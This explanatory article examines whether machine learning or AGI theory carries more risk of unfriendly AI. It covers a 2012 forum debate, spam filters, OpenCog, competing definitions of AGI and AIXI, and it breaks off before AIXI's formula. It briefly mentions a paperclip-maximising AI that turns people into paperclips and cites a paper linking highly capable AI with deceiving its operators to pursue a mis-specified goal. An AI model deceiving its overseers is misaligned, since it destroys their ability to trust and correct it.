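# Narrow AI, machine learning and AGI theory: how far they overlap, and which could produce unfriendly AI

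## The two kinds of research and the claim that their risks differ

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) has two long-standing aims. Most researchers have worked on *narrow AI*, AI built for or competent at one task or a few related tasks, such as reading handwriting or filtering spam. A much smaller group has aimed directly at *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. People who fear that a highly capable AI could greatly harm humanity have long disagreed about which kind of work to fear.

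Around 2012 the disagreement centred on machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by fitting data or feedback instead of following hand-written rules. One side held that machine learning had little to do with the theory of general intelligence and was therefore much less dangerous. The other side thought it was already supplying the general methods an AGI would need.

### The exchange of August 2012

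Both positions appear, in a few lines each, in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum whose members had been arguing about the dangers of AI for some years. On 21 August 2012 one user linked to the news that Vicarious, a "strong AI" startup, had raised $15 million. The next day another user, lincolnquirk, posted *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. He imagined the funding setting off a decade of similar projects, whose staff would have much more incentive to succeed than to be careful, and asked whether there was any way to slow them down. Most of the replies discussed tactics such as open-source competitors, patents and a strike by programmers, or whether anyone should even mention sabotage on a public forum.

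In a shorter exchange, one commenter pointed out that the imagined projects would add little to the work already going into AI as a whole. That is reassuring only if a year of ordinary AI research is about as dangerous as a year of AGI research. Someone replied that AI-related and AGI-related fields are "very different in terms of P(uFAI)".

P(uFAI) is forum shorthand for the probability of unfriendly AI. An *unfriendly AI* is a highly capable AI that acts on goals that conflict with human interests. The term does not imply malice. The stock example on the forum was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The definition requires high capability, so a spam filter that deletes a job offer does not qualify. An AI can be unfriendly without its builders intending it. One participant in the thread expected little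 warning of an unfriendly AI, reasoning that researchers who knew they were making one would stop.

One reason given in the thread for such a large difference between the two fields is that narrow AI and machine learning "don't overlap that much with AGI theory". AGI theory is mathematical work on what a generally intelligent agent is, and the example given was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of such an agent. Someone replied that AIXI looked like an interesting thought experiment with hardly any practical use, and that machine learning researchers were the ones who seemed to be finding "domain-general ways of learning and reasoning".

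The two commenters who went on to argue about machine learning both claimed limited knowledge of it. The first reported strictly undergraduate-level experience, plus some tinkering and a little time in industry, and the second claimed even less. Their exchange is therefore poor evidence about the state of the field, but it shows clearly what they disagreed about. The first said that a project might use a clever new variation on a neural network, but that most of the labour would go into specialised preprocessing to turn the raw input into something the network could use, and none of that labour would carry over to a different class of inputs. The second agreed that the applications were useless for AGI but thought people would eventually build an AGI on the sort of general theory behind them (probabilistic networks, support vector machines, clustering). A further comment mentioned a recent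 paper that had successfully applied one strategy to both understanding images and parsing sentences. The description fits work that Richard Socher and colleagues published in 2011.

Elsewhere in the thread, one commenter thought a working AGI was more likely to come from widening the abilities of a working driverless car than from an academic programme. Another agreed, arguing that evolution seemed to have produced general intelligence in much the same way, by stacking specialised modules on one another. One opponent objected that a car with modules for driving, walking and playing the guitar is no closer to holding a conversation, and another remarked that nobody could derive Legoland by generalising a single blue brick.

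Vicarious, the company that prompted the argument, turned out to be hard to classify as either AGI or narrow machine learning. It described its goal as general intelligence, and lincolnquirk treated it as an AGI project. But its best-known result, a vision model that learned to read CAPTCHAs (the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots), is narrow machine learning by the thread's own categories.

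### What a machine learning researcher did

A spam filter shows the working parts. The researcher first chooses a *model*, a formula containing adjustable numbers, or parameters. One of the simplest is logistic regression. It represents an email as a list of features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, where each might be 1 if a certain word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. Each feature has a weight *w*. The model adds up the weights of the words that occur, plus a constant, to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability that the email is spam:

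*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A large positive total gives a probability near 1 and a large negative total gives one near 0.

The researcher next needs *training data*, in this case thousands of emails that people have marked as spam (*y* = 1) or legitimate (*y* = 0), and an *objective*, a quantity for the training procedure to minimize or maximize. For logistic regression, the usual objective is the average penalty over all the examples, where the penalty is −log *p* for a spam email and −log(1 − *p*) for a legitimate one. This penalty is large for a confident mistake and close to zero for a confident correct answer.

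Training then consists of many small corrections. After each example, the procedure changes every weight by −η(*p* − *y*)*x*, where η is a small step size. Suppose the model gives a spam email containing the word "prize" a 0.2 probability of being spam. The error *p* − *y* is −0.8, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight on "prize" goes up by 0.08. The next such email gets a slightly higher score, although nobody has written a rule about the word "prize".

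A model with a low penalty on its training data can still do badly on new data. If it is flexible enough to capture complicated patterns, it can also fit the noise in its examples, a failure known as overfitting. The forum's reference page on *machine learning* describes this trade-off. It also distinguishes learning from labelled data, as in the spam filter, from learning that looks for clusters and other patterns in unlabelled data. The page describes the aim with labelled data as predicting labels for new cases "from the same distribution", which means the new emails have to resemble the old ones. This restriction is a large part of what people meant when they called such systems narrow.

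In reinforcement learning, another branch of the field, a program called an *agent* takes actions in an environment without being given the correct ones. It receives a *reward*, a numerical signal that it is built or trained to increase. A backgammon program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The objective is usually the expected sum of future rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the reward arrives only at the end of the game, the agent has to learn which earlier moves contributed to it. Its moves also determine what data it receives, which is not true of a spam filter during training.

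Most of the machine learning in commercial use around 2012 was no more exotic than a spam filter. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, made this point in comments that the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) posted on his blog. Ng wrote that the most common learning algorithm in Silicon Valley was probably logistic regression, "only applied at massive scale", and he credited much of the Valley's progress to the volume of data. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, recalls turning to machine learning in 2007 after reading about superintelligence. He found the textbooks very far from what he had imagined and thought, "AI programs are just a bunch of hacks."

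The spam filter also helps explain why the two sides in 2012 disagreed about the same field. The finished filter is very narrow. Its features are words, its weights encode facts about spam, and it is useless for anything else. But the formula and the correction rule are not specific to email. Once somebody has prepared suitable features, a bank can use both to predict defaults, and a hospital can use them on tumours. So the skeptic who complained about preprocessing was right that each product was built for one task, and the commenter who saw domain-general methods was right that the same algorithms could be used in many domains. They could not settle how much of the hand preparation would eventually prove unnecessary.

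### How AGI became the name of a field

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. By the 1990s, after several rounds of such forecasts had failed, many mainstream AI researchers preferred not to mention human-level AI and concentrated on specific problems with measurable results. Those who still wanted to build a thinking machine had no agreed name for their work.

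Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* describes how the term was chosen. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would cause offence. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had previously worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but liked the alternatives less. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude description of Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten the world champion. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

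The phrase later turned out to be older. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used it in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers, when discussing fully automated military production and operations. Gubrud lived near Goertzel, but they did not meet until Gubrud came to an AGI conference. Nothing suggests that Legg had seen the article.

Springer published the book (Goertzel gives the year as 2005, though the copyright date is 2007), and a regular series of AGI conferences began in Memphis in 2008. AGI now had a name, a volume of papers and an annual meeting, so researchers could identify it as their field, and the commenters of 2012 could expect readers to understand "AGI-related fields". Goertzel has doubts about all three words in "artificial general intelligence". He particularly objects to "general" because no real-world system will ever be totally general, although some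 are more general than others.

The new AGI field had two halves with little in common. AGI theorists studied what an ideally intelligent agent would do if computing power were no obstacle, and they produced definitions and theorems, with AIXI as the main example. The other half built *cognitive architectures*, hand-designed systems that combine memory, reasoning, learning and other modules in the hope of general intelligence. Their designers decide which parts a mind needs and how those parts should exchange information, then write them. This tradition is older than the name AGI. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar, a well-known example, in the early 1980s. When the LessWrong commenters contrasted machine learning with "AGI theory … AIXI", they left out cognitive architectures, the half of the AGI field that was writing software.

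### OpenCog

One participant in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* did have that half in mind. This commenter pictured an AGI with a huge number of reasoning techniques. It would try them on each new problem, starting with those that had worked on similar problems, until something worked. The hard parts would be finding a data format that all the techniques could share and balancing the modules against each other. The commenter credited the idea to OpenCog, an open-source architecture that Goertzel and a group of collaborators launched in 2008.

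OpenCog's shared format is a database called the AtomSpace. Its entries, or Atoms, are either nodes, which stand for things and concepts, or links, which stand for relations between them. For example, a link from "terrier" to "pet" records that terriers tend to be pets. The link has a strength, say 0.9, and a separate number for how much evidence supports that figure. A person can read the entry directly.

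Several programs work on this store at once. One of them, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws inferences. Suppose the AtomSpace holds a strength of 0.9 for "terriers are pets" and 0.8 for "pets are vaccinated", and that 20% of all the animals it covers are pets and 30% are vaccinated. The program can then estimate how likely a terrier is to be vaccinated. If pet terriers are vaccinated at the same rate as other pets, they contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the estimate. The remaining tenth of terriers are not pets. Vaccinated pets make up 16% of all animals, so vaccinated non-pets make up 14%. Non-pets are 80% of all animals, so their vaccination rate is 0.14 / 0.8 = 0.175. Adding a tenth of that to 0.72 gives about 0.74, and the program writes a new link from "terrier" to "vaccinated" with that strength.

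Without guidance, a program like this would keep deriving links forever, most of them pointless. OpenCog therefore has an attention system that gives each Atom an amount of importance. Importance spreads along links from Atoms in current use to their neighbours, and the inference program works on the Atoms that have the most. The system can eventually remove from memory Atoms that have had little importance for a long time. Another component, MOSES, evolves small programs by generating many candidates, scoring them on a task, and producing variations on the best. Goertzel hopes the components will achieve what he calls "cognitive synergy", meaning that when one gets stuck, another supplies what it lacks.

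The designers of a neural network choose the arrangement of its simple units and the training objective, and training sets the parameters, which now number in the billions or more in a large network. What the network learns about terriers is spread across those parameters rather than stored as an explicit entry that terriers are pets, so researchers have to search for it. OpenCog's designers planned to write its top-level goals into the AtomSpace as explicit Atoms, but people who train a network can write down only the objective and have to find out afterwards what aims the training produced.

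OpenCog did use machine learning, however. MOSES improves its programs by scoring them on data, which is machine learning by any ordinary definition. Designers of cognitive architectures could use such methods without leaving their own field. This practice fits a remark in the 2012 thread that narrow AIs would not grow into an AGI but "contain parts that can be used to build one".

The programme still exists at the margins of AI research. Developers used OpenCog to control virtual animals and some robots, and they applied MOSES to genetic data, but the synergy between the components never produced anything close to general intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues have since redesigned the system as OpenCog Hyperon, which they described in 2023. It has its own programming language, MeTTa, and can use neural networks as components. The leading general-purpose AI systems of 2026 are language models,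 which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further with feedback. None of them descends from OpenCog or any other cognitive architecture.

### The argument, step by step

The case for a large difference in risk takes up only two sentences in the thread. It needs several more steps to be valid, and a sympathetic reconstruction would go like this:

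1. Narrow and general AI differ in kind, so that competence at one task, however great, is not a stage on the way to general intelligence.
2. Machine learning produces narrow AI, and its techniques do not lead to general intelligence.
3. Machine learning shares little with AGI theory, in its people or in its mathematics.
4. A general agent of the sort that AGI theory describes would be unfriendly unless its builders found a way to prevent it.
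5. A narrow AI, even a very good one, does not come to pursue goals that conflict seriously with human interests.
6. Therefore a given amount of AGI research adds much more to P(uFAI) than the same amount of machine learning research.

People in the thread explicitly state only the premise that the two kinds of research overlap little and the conclusion that their risks differ. The premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because two fields can have nothing in common and both be dangerous, as nuclear physics and virology are. To conclude that narrow AI and machine learning research is safe because it is separate from AGI research, one must also assume that general intelligence can come only from AGI research. The commenter who called AIXI a thought experiment denied that assumption.

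The denial could reverse the conclusion's ranking of the two risks, though nobody in the exchange pointed this out. The probability that a research stream produces an unfriendly AI is the probability that it produces a highly capable AI at all, multiplied by the probability that such an AI would be unfriendly. If AIXI is of no practical use, the first probability is close to zero, and so is the product, even if anything resembling AIXI would almost certainly be unfriendly. Machine learning could have a far better chance of turning out well and still be the greater risk, because it is the stream that produces highly capable AI. On those assumptions, the less machine learning has in common with AGI theory, the less of the danger comes from AGI theory, and the conclusion ranks the two risks in the wrong order.

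Some people at the time did not accept the separation. William Rapaport's *Can't we just talk?* summarises a 2013 chapter by Itamar Arel. Arel argued that AGI was inevitable and might be reached by combining deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), a "scalable situation inference engine", and reinforcement learning to make the decisions. He also thought that a devastating conflict between humanity and a reward-driven AGI was unavoidable. He therefore agreed with the pessimists about general agents, but he expected such an agent to come from the research that the LessWrong argument had classed as comparatively safe.

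## What "narrow" and "general" can mean

In the 2012 case for a large difference in risk, narrowness is treated as a single property that a piece of AI either has or lacks. In practice, people use "narrow" to describe at least four things: a system's range of competence, its training objective, the technique behind it, and the aim of the researchers. AI can be narrow in one of these senses but not another. The usual definition of narrow AI covers two of them, since it includes AI that is either built for or competent at one task or a few related tasks.

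### Four senses of "narrow"

A system has *narrow competence* if it performs well on only one task or a small family of related tasks. Testers can check this by giving the finished system other tasks. The result depends on which tasks they choose and how well the system must do to pass, so competence is a matter of degree.

A system has a *narrow objective* if its training optimizes a measure of performance at one task. The objective here includes the data or environment as well as the formula, because the formula alone does not determine the task. For example, the loss used to train a logistic regression measures spam detection only when it is applied to emails labeled as spam or not spam.

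A *narrow technique* is a method that researchers must redesign before they can apply it to a different task. A library of chess openings is one example. Logistic regression is not a narrow technique, although people have used it to make thousands of narrow products.

Researchers have a *narrow aim* if they want a system for one task and would consider the work finished once they had it. People who ultimately want AGI can still spend years building single-task systems.

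### Five hard examples

IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that the engineers had mostly written by hand, so it had hardly any training objective. Searching ahead through possible moves works in many games, but the scoring of pawn structure and king safety, and the custom chips that did it, were useful only for chess.

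A support vector machine, one of the methods named in the 2012 thread, can do the same job as the logistic regression spam filter. Each email is again a list of features *x*, and training looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that put spam (*y* = 1) and legitimate email (*y* = −1) on opposite sides of a boundary, with as wide a gap between them as possible. It does this by minimizing

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*))

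The first term is small when the gap is wide. The sum adds a penalty for each email that falls inside the gap or on the wrong side, and *C* sets how much those errors count. As with logistic regression, the formula is not specific to email, but the finished filter can do only one job.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its training penalizes differences between predicted structures and structures measured in laboratories. Parts of its neural network resemble those in language models, while other parts encode facts about protein geometry and evolution that would be no use elsewhere.

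DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from nothing but the rules. For each position its network outputs a predicted result *v* and a probability *p* for each move. A search uses these outputs to look ahead, and it usually finds better moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training then minimizes

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. Here *z* is the actual result of the game and π is the share of the search spent on each move, so the network learns to predict both who wins and what the search will prefer. The same procedure also learned Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network cannot play Go.

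The basic objective of a language model is the same −log *p* penalty used in logistic regression, where *p* is now the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next.

| System | Competence | Training objective | Technique | Researchers' aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Narrow: chess | Almost none; hand-written scoring of positions | Mixed: general search, chess-only scoring and chips | Narrow: beat the champion |
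| Support vector machine as spam filter | Narrow: spam | Narrow: separate labelled emails | General: any labelled examples turned into numbers | Narrow: a working filter |
| AlphaFold | Narrow: protein structure | Narrow: match measured structures | Mixed: general network parts, protein-specific design | Narrow project at a company that wants AGI |
| AlphaZero playing chess | Narrow: one game per network | Narrow: predict results and search choices | Fairly general: board games with known rules | General: one learning method for many games |
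| Language model | Wide | Narrow at first: predict the next piece of text | General: similar networks learn images and sound | Once mostly narrow, such as translation; now often AGI |

Language models are hard to classify as narrow or general because their abilities are much broader than the task they are trained on. In George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, explains that predicting text is a specific task, like playing chess, but doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. Predicting the word after "the capital of Mongolia is" requires geography, and predicting the number after an equals sign requires arithmetic. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system gains much broader abilities in mastering it.

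We would not have predicted this from human psychology, since people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or play chess, as Musser points out. Developers now usually train language models further, on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers, so "narrow objective" describes only the first phase of training. But Musser counts even the earliest large language models as general, though they were "barely articulate".

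### How the argument slides between senses

In its simplest form, the 2012 argument is that machine learning is narrow, narrow AI is not dangerous, and so machine learning is not dangerous. The claim that narrow AI is not dangerous is most plausible if "narrow" means narrow competence, since a program that can only sort email cannot outwit anyone. For the conclusion to follow, "machine learning is narrow" must then mean that every system machine learning produces, now or later, will have narrow competence.

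The evidence in 2012 that machine learning was narrow came from its products, its training objectives and its researchers' aims. The products were narrow, but a technique can have uses beyond any one product, as the support vector machine and AlphaZero both illustrate. The training objectives were narrow too, but the language model shows that a system's objective can be a poor guide to its competence. Most researchers also had narrow aims, but those aims did not limit what other people could do with their work. In 2017, for example, a team at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, in a paper mainly about machine translation.

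The commenter who said that machine learning researchers were finding "domain-general ways of learning and reasoning" risked a similar mistake in the other direction. A technique can be useful in every domain yet produce only single-purpose systems, one for each dataset, as the support vector machine mostly has. Arguing that general techniques will lead to AGI requires evidence that some technique produces wide competence in a single system.

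### Definitions that testers can apply to a system

Recent definitions of AGI mostly concern competence. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and argued that a good one should be based on "capabilities, not processes". By that principle, a system can qualify as AGI regardless of what objective its developer used or whether it thinks like a person.

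The Google DeepMind scheme rates systems on two scales. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some standard, and *performance* is how high that standard is. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach the level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system at the 99th percentile on four tasks out of ten and below the 50th on the other six would therefore not be a Competent AGI, while one at the 55th percentile on all ten would be.

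Morris and colleagues class Deep Blue as Virtuoso Narrow AI, and AlphaFold and AlphaZero as Superhuman Narrow AI. They put the language models of September 2023 at Emerging AGI, because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), notes that a 2025 update of the paper still uses "emerging" rather than "competent". Morris and colleagues expect the risks from all narrow systems, and from general ones below Expert, to come more from human actions such as misuse. They associate an AI that deceives its operators to achieve a mis-specified goal with the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels of general AI.

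The scheme is imprecise about generality, where this question most needs precision. It has five levels of performance above "No AI" but only two of generality, and Morris and colleagues decline to specify exactly which tasks count or what share of them a general system must pass. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the two levels of generality with five, based on the breadth of tasks that an agent has mastered. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the earlier scheme makes generality binary.

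*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its cognitive abilities. Its tests are adapted from human ones and based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence-test results. The framework has ten components, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%.

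| Component (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

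Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which means that neither could take in something new, such as the plot of a story, and keep it for later. Developers partly make up for this by letting a model read very long inputs, such as a whole set of documents at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. They also caution against relying on the total score, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

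Google DeepMind has since proposed a more detailed method. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties and would compare a system's performance in each with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They have not published results for any real system. Their comparison group also differs from that of Morris and colleagues, who compare a system's code with that of people who can program.

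*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, gives simpler, informal definitions. AGI is a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to "Competent AGI". Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. The report's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. The report ties both terms loosely to the Legg-Hutter measure, a formal score for an agent's average performance across all computable tasks.

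Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to be AGI. They also cite AI-generated proofs of major open problems in mathematics. These claims are consistent, because proving a famous theorem is very strong evidence of performance but much weaker evidence of generality.

All three verdicts therefore place the models they cover below human-level AGI. But the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues stop at GPT-5, and Morris and colleagues made their original ratings in 2023, so neither set shows how close the leading models of late 2026 are to that level.

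### Objections to the term

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced its arrival. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which Morris and colleagues match to their Virtuoso level. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI already existed, based only on the breadth of language models. Morris and colleagues would call such models Emerging AGI, three levels below Virtuoso. Two people can therefore agree completely about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

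This ambiguity has turned some prominent people in the field against the term. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng complains that AGI "has become a term of hype". According to Wu Jiangfeng's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the term extremely vague shortly before the Astra release.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the fullest case against it. They argue that a shared word creates an illusion of shared goals, and that definitions of AGI contain hidden social and political values, as when a company equates intelligence with economic output. They also list eight notions of generality that machine learning researchers use, often without saying which they mean. For example, they distinguish a system that people could train for any task from one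 that can already perform many. The 2012 argument blurred this distinction between technique and competence.

They recommend that researchers replace AGI with several specific goals. This only partly helps in judging danger. Someone worried about AI-assisted hacking can and should measure hacking ability, without any theory of general intelligence. But the fear behind "unfriendly AI" was of a system that could get around obstacles nobody had listed in advance, and judging that danger requires at least a rough idea of breadth.

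Numerical scores are open to the same criticism. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory fixes the list of abilities, but that somebody still has to choose the weights, adapt the tests and decide how to combine the results. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to about 52%, and leaving that ability out would raise it to about 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings would be reasonable.

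François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to most benchmarks for a different reason, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises. He argues that they measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, so a high score need not reflect any ability to learn something new. He designed his ARC tests to measure that ability. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisation that runs the test says that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The gap between the two results also makes it unclear whether the ability belongs to the model alone or to the model plus the software around it. Burnell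 and colleagues would test the whole system, though they concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. A quip usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) reports that chess mattered less in discussions of intelligence after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. It also reports that the language model GPT-4.5 barely made the news when it passed the Turing test in 2025. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter says people redefine intelligence in this way because they want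 to keep humanity distinct.

The effect could badly bias the distinction between narrow and general AI. Suppose people list ten tasks that they think only a general intelligence could perform, and machine learning systems then perform nine of them. If people relabel each task as narrow once a machine can do it, they will count nine successes for narrow AI and none for general AI. Only a complete human-level system could then count against the claim that machine learning produces only narrow AI, and by then a warning would come very late.

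Some of the relabelling was justified, however. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to suspect that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the best human chess player. Deep Blue won but could do nothing else, which showed that chess did not require broad intelligence. The same reasoning does not work for language models, since the system that writes essays also translates and programs. A fair way to judge whether relabelling is justified is to ask whether the ability arrived alone or along with many others.

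Musser argues that the field used to redraw the boundary to keep machines and humans apart, but that the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase it. Where the boundary lies also matters financially, because under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights last until OpenAI reaches AGI. Scientific American reports that an independent panel of experts now has to verify any declaration that OpenAI has done so.

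Fixing the test in advance limits both biases, and the definitions differ in how far they do this. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also lets a determined sceptic keep looking for tasks the system fails, and there will probably always be some. Morris and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a pass on most tasks rather than all. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities from a theory that psychologists developed for people, so nobody can drop mathematics from the list just because machines have become good at it.

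## AIXI, the formal theory of a general agent

The scales and tests in the previous section rate existing AI systems. Marcus Hutter instead approached general intelligence by looking for a formula for the action that an ideal agent would take in any situation, whether or not anybody could build such an agent. He published a first version in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and researchers now call the agent AIXI.

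In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) begins by assuming unlimited computing power, but notes that this does not make the problem of AI trivial. Unlimited computing power would be enough to play perfect chess, because the rules define perfect play, but not to drive a car, because nobody has defined that problem exactly. AIXI is his proposed definition of the AI problem in general.

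### Actions, observations and rewards

The setting is reinforcement learning. In each cycle *k*, the agent takes an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ. For a robot, the action might be a motor command and the observation a camera image. The agent runs for a fixed number of cycles, *m*, and aims to maximize its total reward. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every history the agent could have experienced.

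Most work on reinforcement learning makes the problem easier by adding assumptions, such as that the latest observation contains everything relevant or that the rules never change. AIXI needs neither assumption. The environment's reply can depend on everything that has happened since the first cycle. AIXI requires only that the environment be *computable*, meaning that some program could work out its replies, or their probabilities, from the agent's actions. If a computer could in principle simulate physics, as most researchers suppose, every real situation meets this requirement, including those with people in them.

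### Programs as hypotheses

An agent that knew which program its environment was running could find the best policy by calculation alone. AIXI does not know, so it treats every program as a hypothesis. Fix a universal machine *U*, a computer that can run any program, and write each program *q* as a string of ℓ(*q*) bits. Before any experience, the program gets a weight of

2^(−ℓ(*q*))

so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. These are the chances of producing each program by flipping a coin for every bit.

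The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Hutter and Shane Legg, illustrates it with a standard puzzle from intelligence tests. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2*k*, which gives 10 as the next number. It also fits 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, which gives 58. Nearly everyone answers 10, and an agent using these weights would too, because the rule for 10 takes fewer bits to write. The agent would still give the longer rule some weight, in case the next number turned out to be 58.

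The agent updates the weights as it gains experience. If a program always gives definite replies, one wrong reply eliminates it, and the agent rescales the surviving weights so that they add up to one. If a hypothesis only gives probabilities, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair and another is that it lands heads 90% of the time. After one head, the agent multiplies their weights by 0.5 and 0.9 and rescales. After ten heads in a row, the ratio of the second weight to the first is about 350 times what it was at the start.

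Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field, proposed this way of predicting in 1964, for a predictor that watches a sequence without acting on it. *Solomonoff induction* is prediction by the weighted mixture of all programs that fit the data. In 1978 he proved a remarkably strong guarantee for it. Let μ be the process that really generates a sequence of bits, and let *K*(μ) be the length of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Let μₜ be the true probability that bit number *t* is 0, given the bits before it, and let ξₜ be the mixture's estimate of that probability. Then, up to a fixed constant,

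Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · *K*(μ)

where E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The sum runs over infinitely many predictions and yet stays finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If a 100-bit program describes the process, the expected squared errors add up to about 35 at most, ignoring the constant. The mixture can then expect to be wrong by 0.5 or more fewer than 140 times in an unlimited future.

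The bound follows because the mixture contains μ itself, with a weight of about 2^(−*K*(μ)). The mixture therefore gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. If we divide μ's probability by the mixture's, the logarithm of the result is at most *K*(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence. That logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the squared error, so the expected total squared error is at most half of *K*(μ) ln 2.

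The argument also holds when the predictor acts. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a version for agents that limits the total squared error in predicting observations and rewards to *K*(μ) ln 2. This limit holds for any sequence of actions, but it covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. It does not limit the agent's error about actions it never tries.

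### The formula

AIXI joins this predictor to a planner. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. Here braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over:

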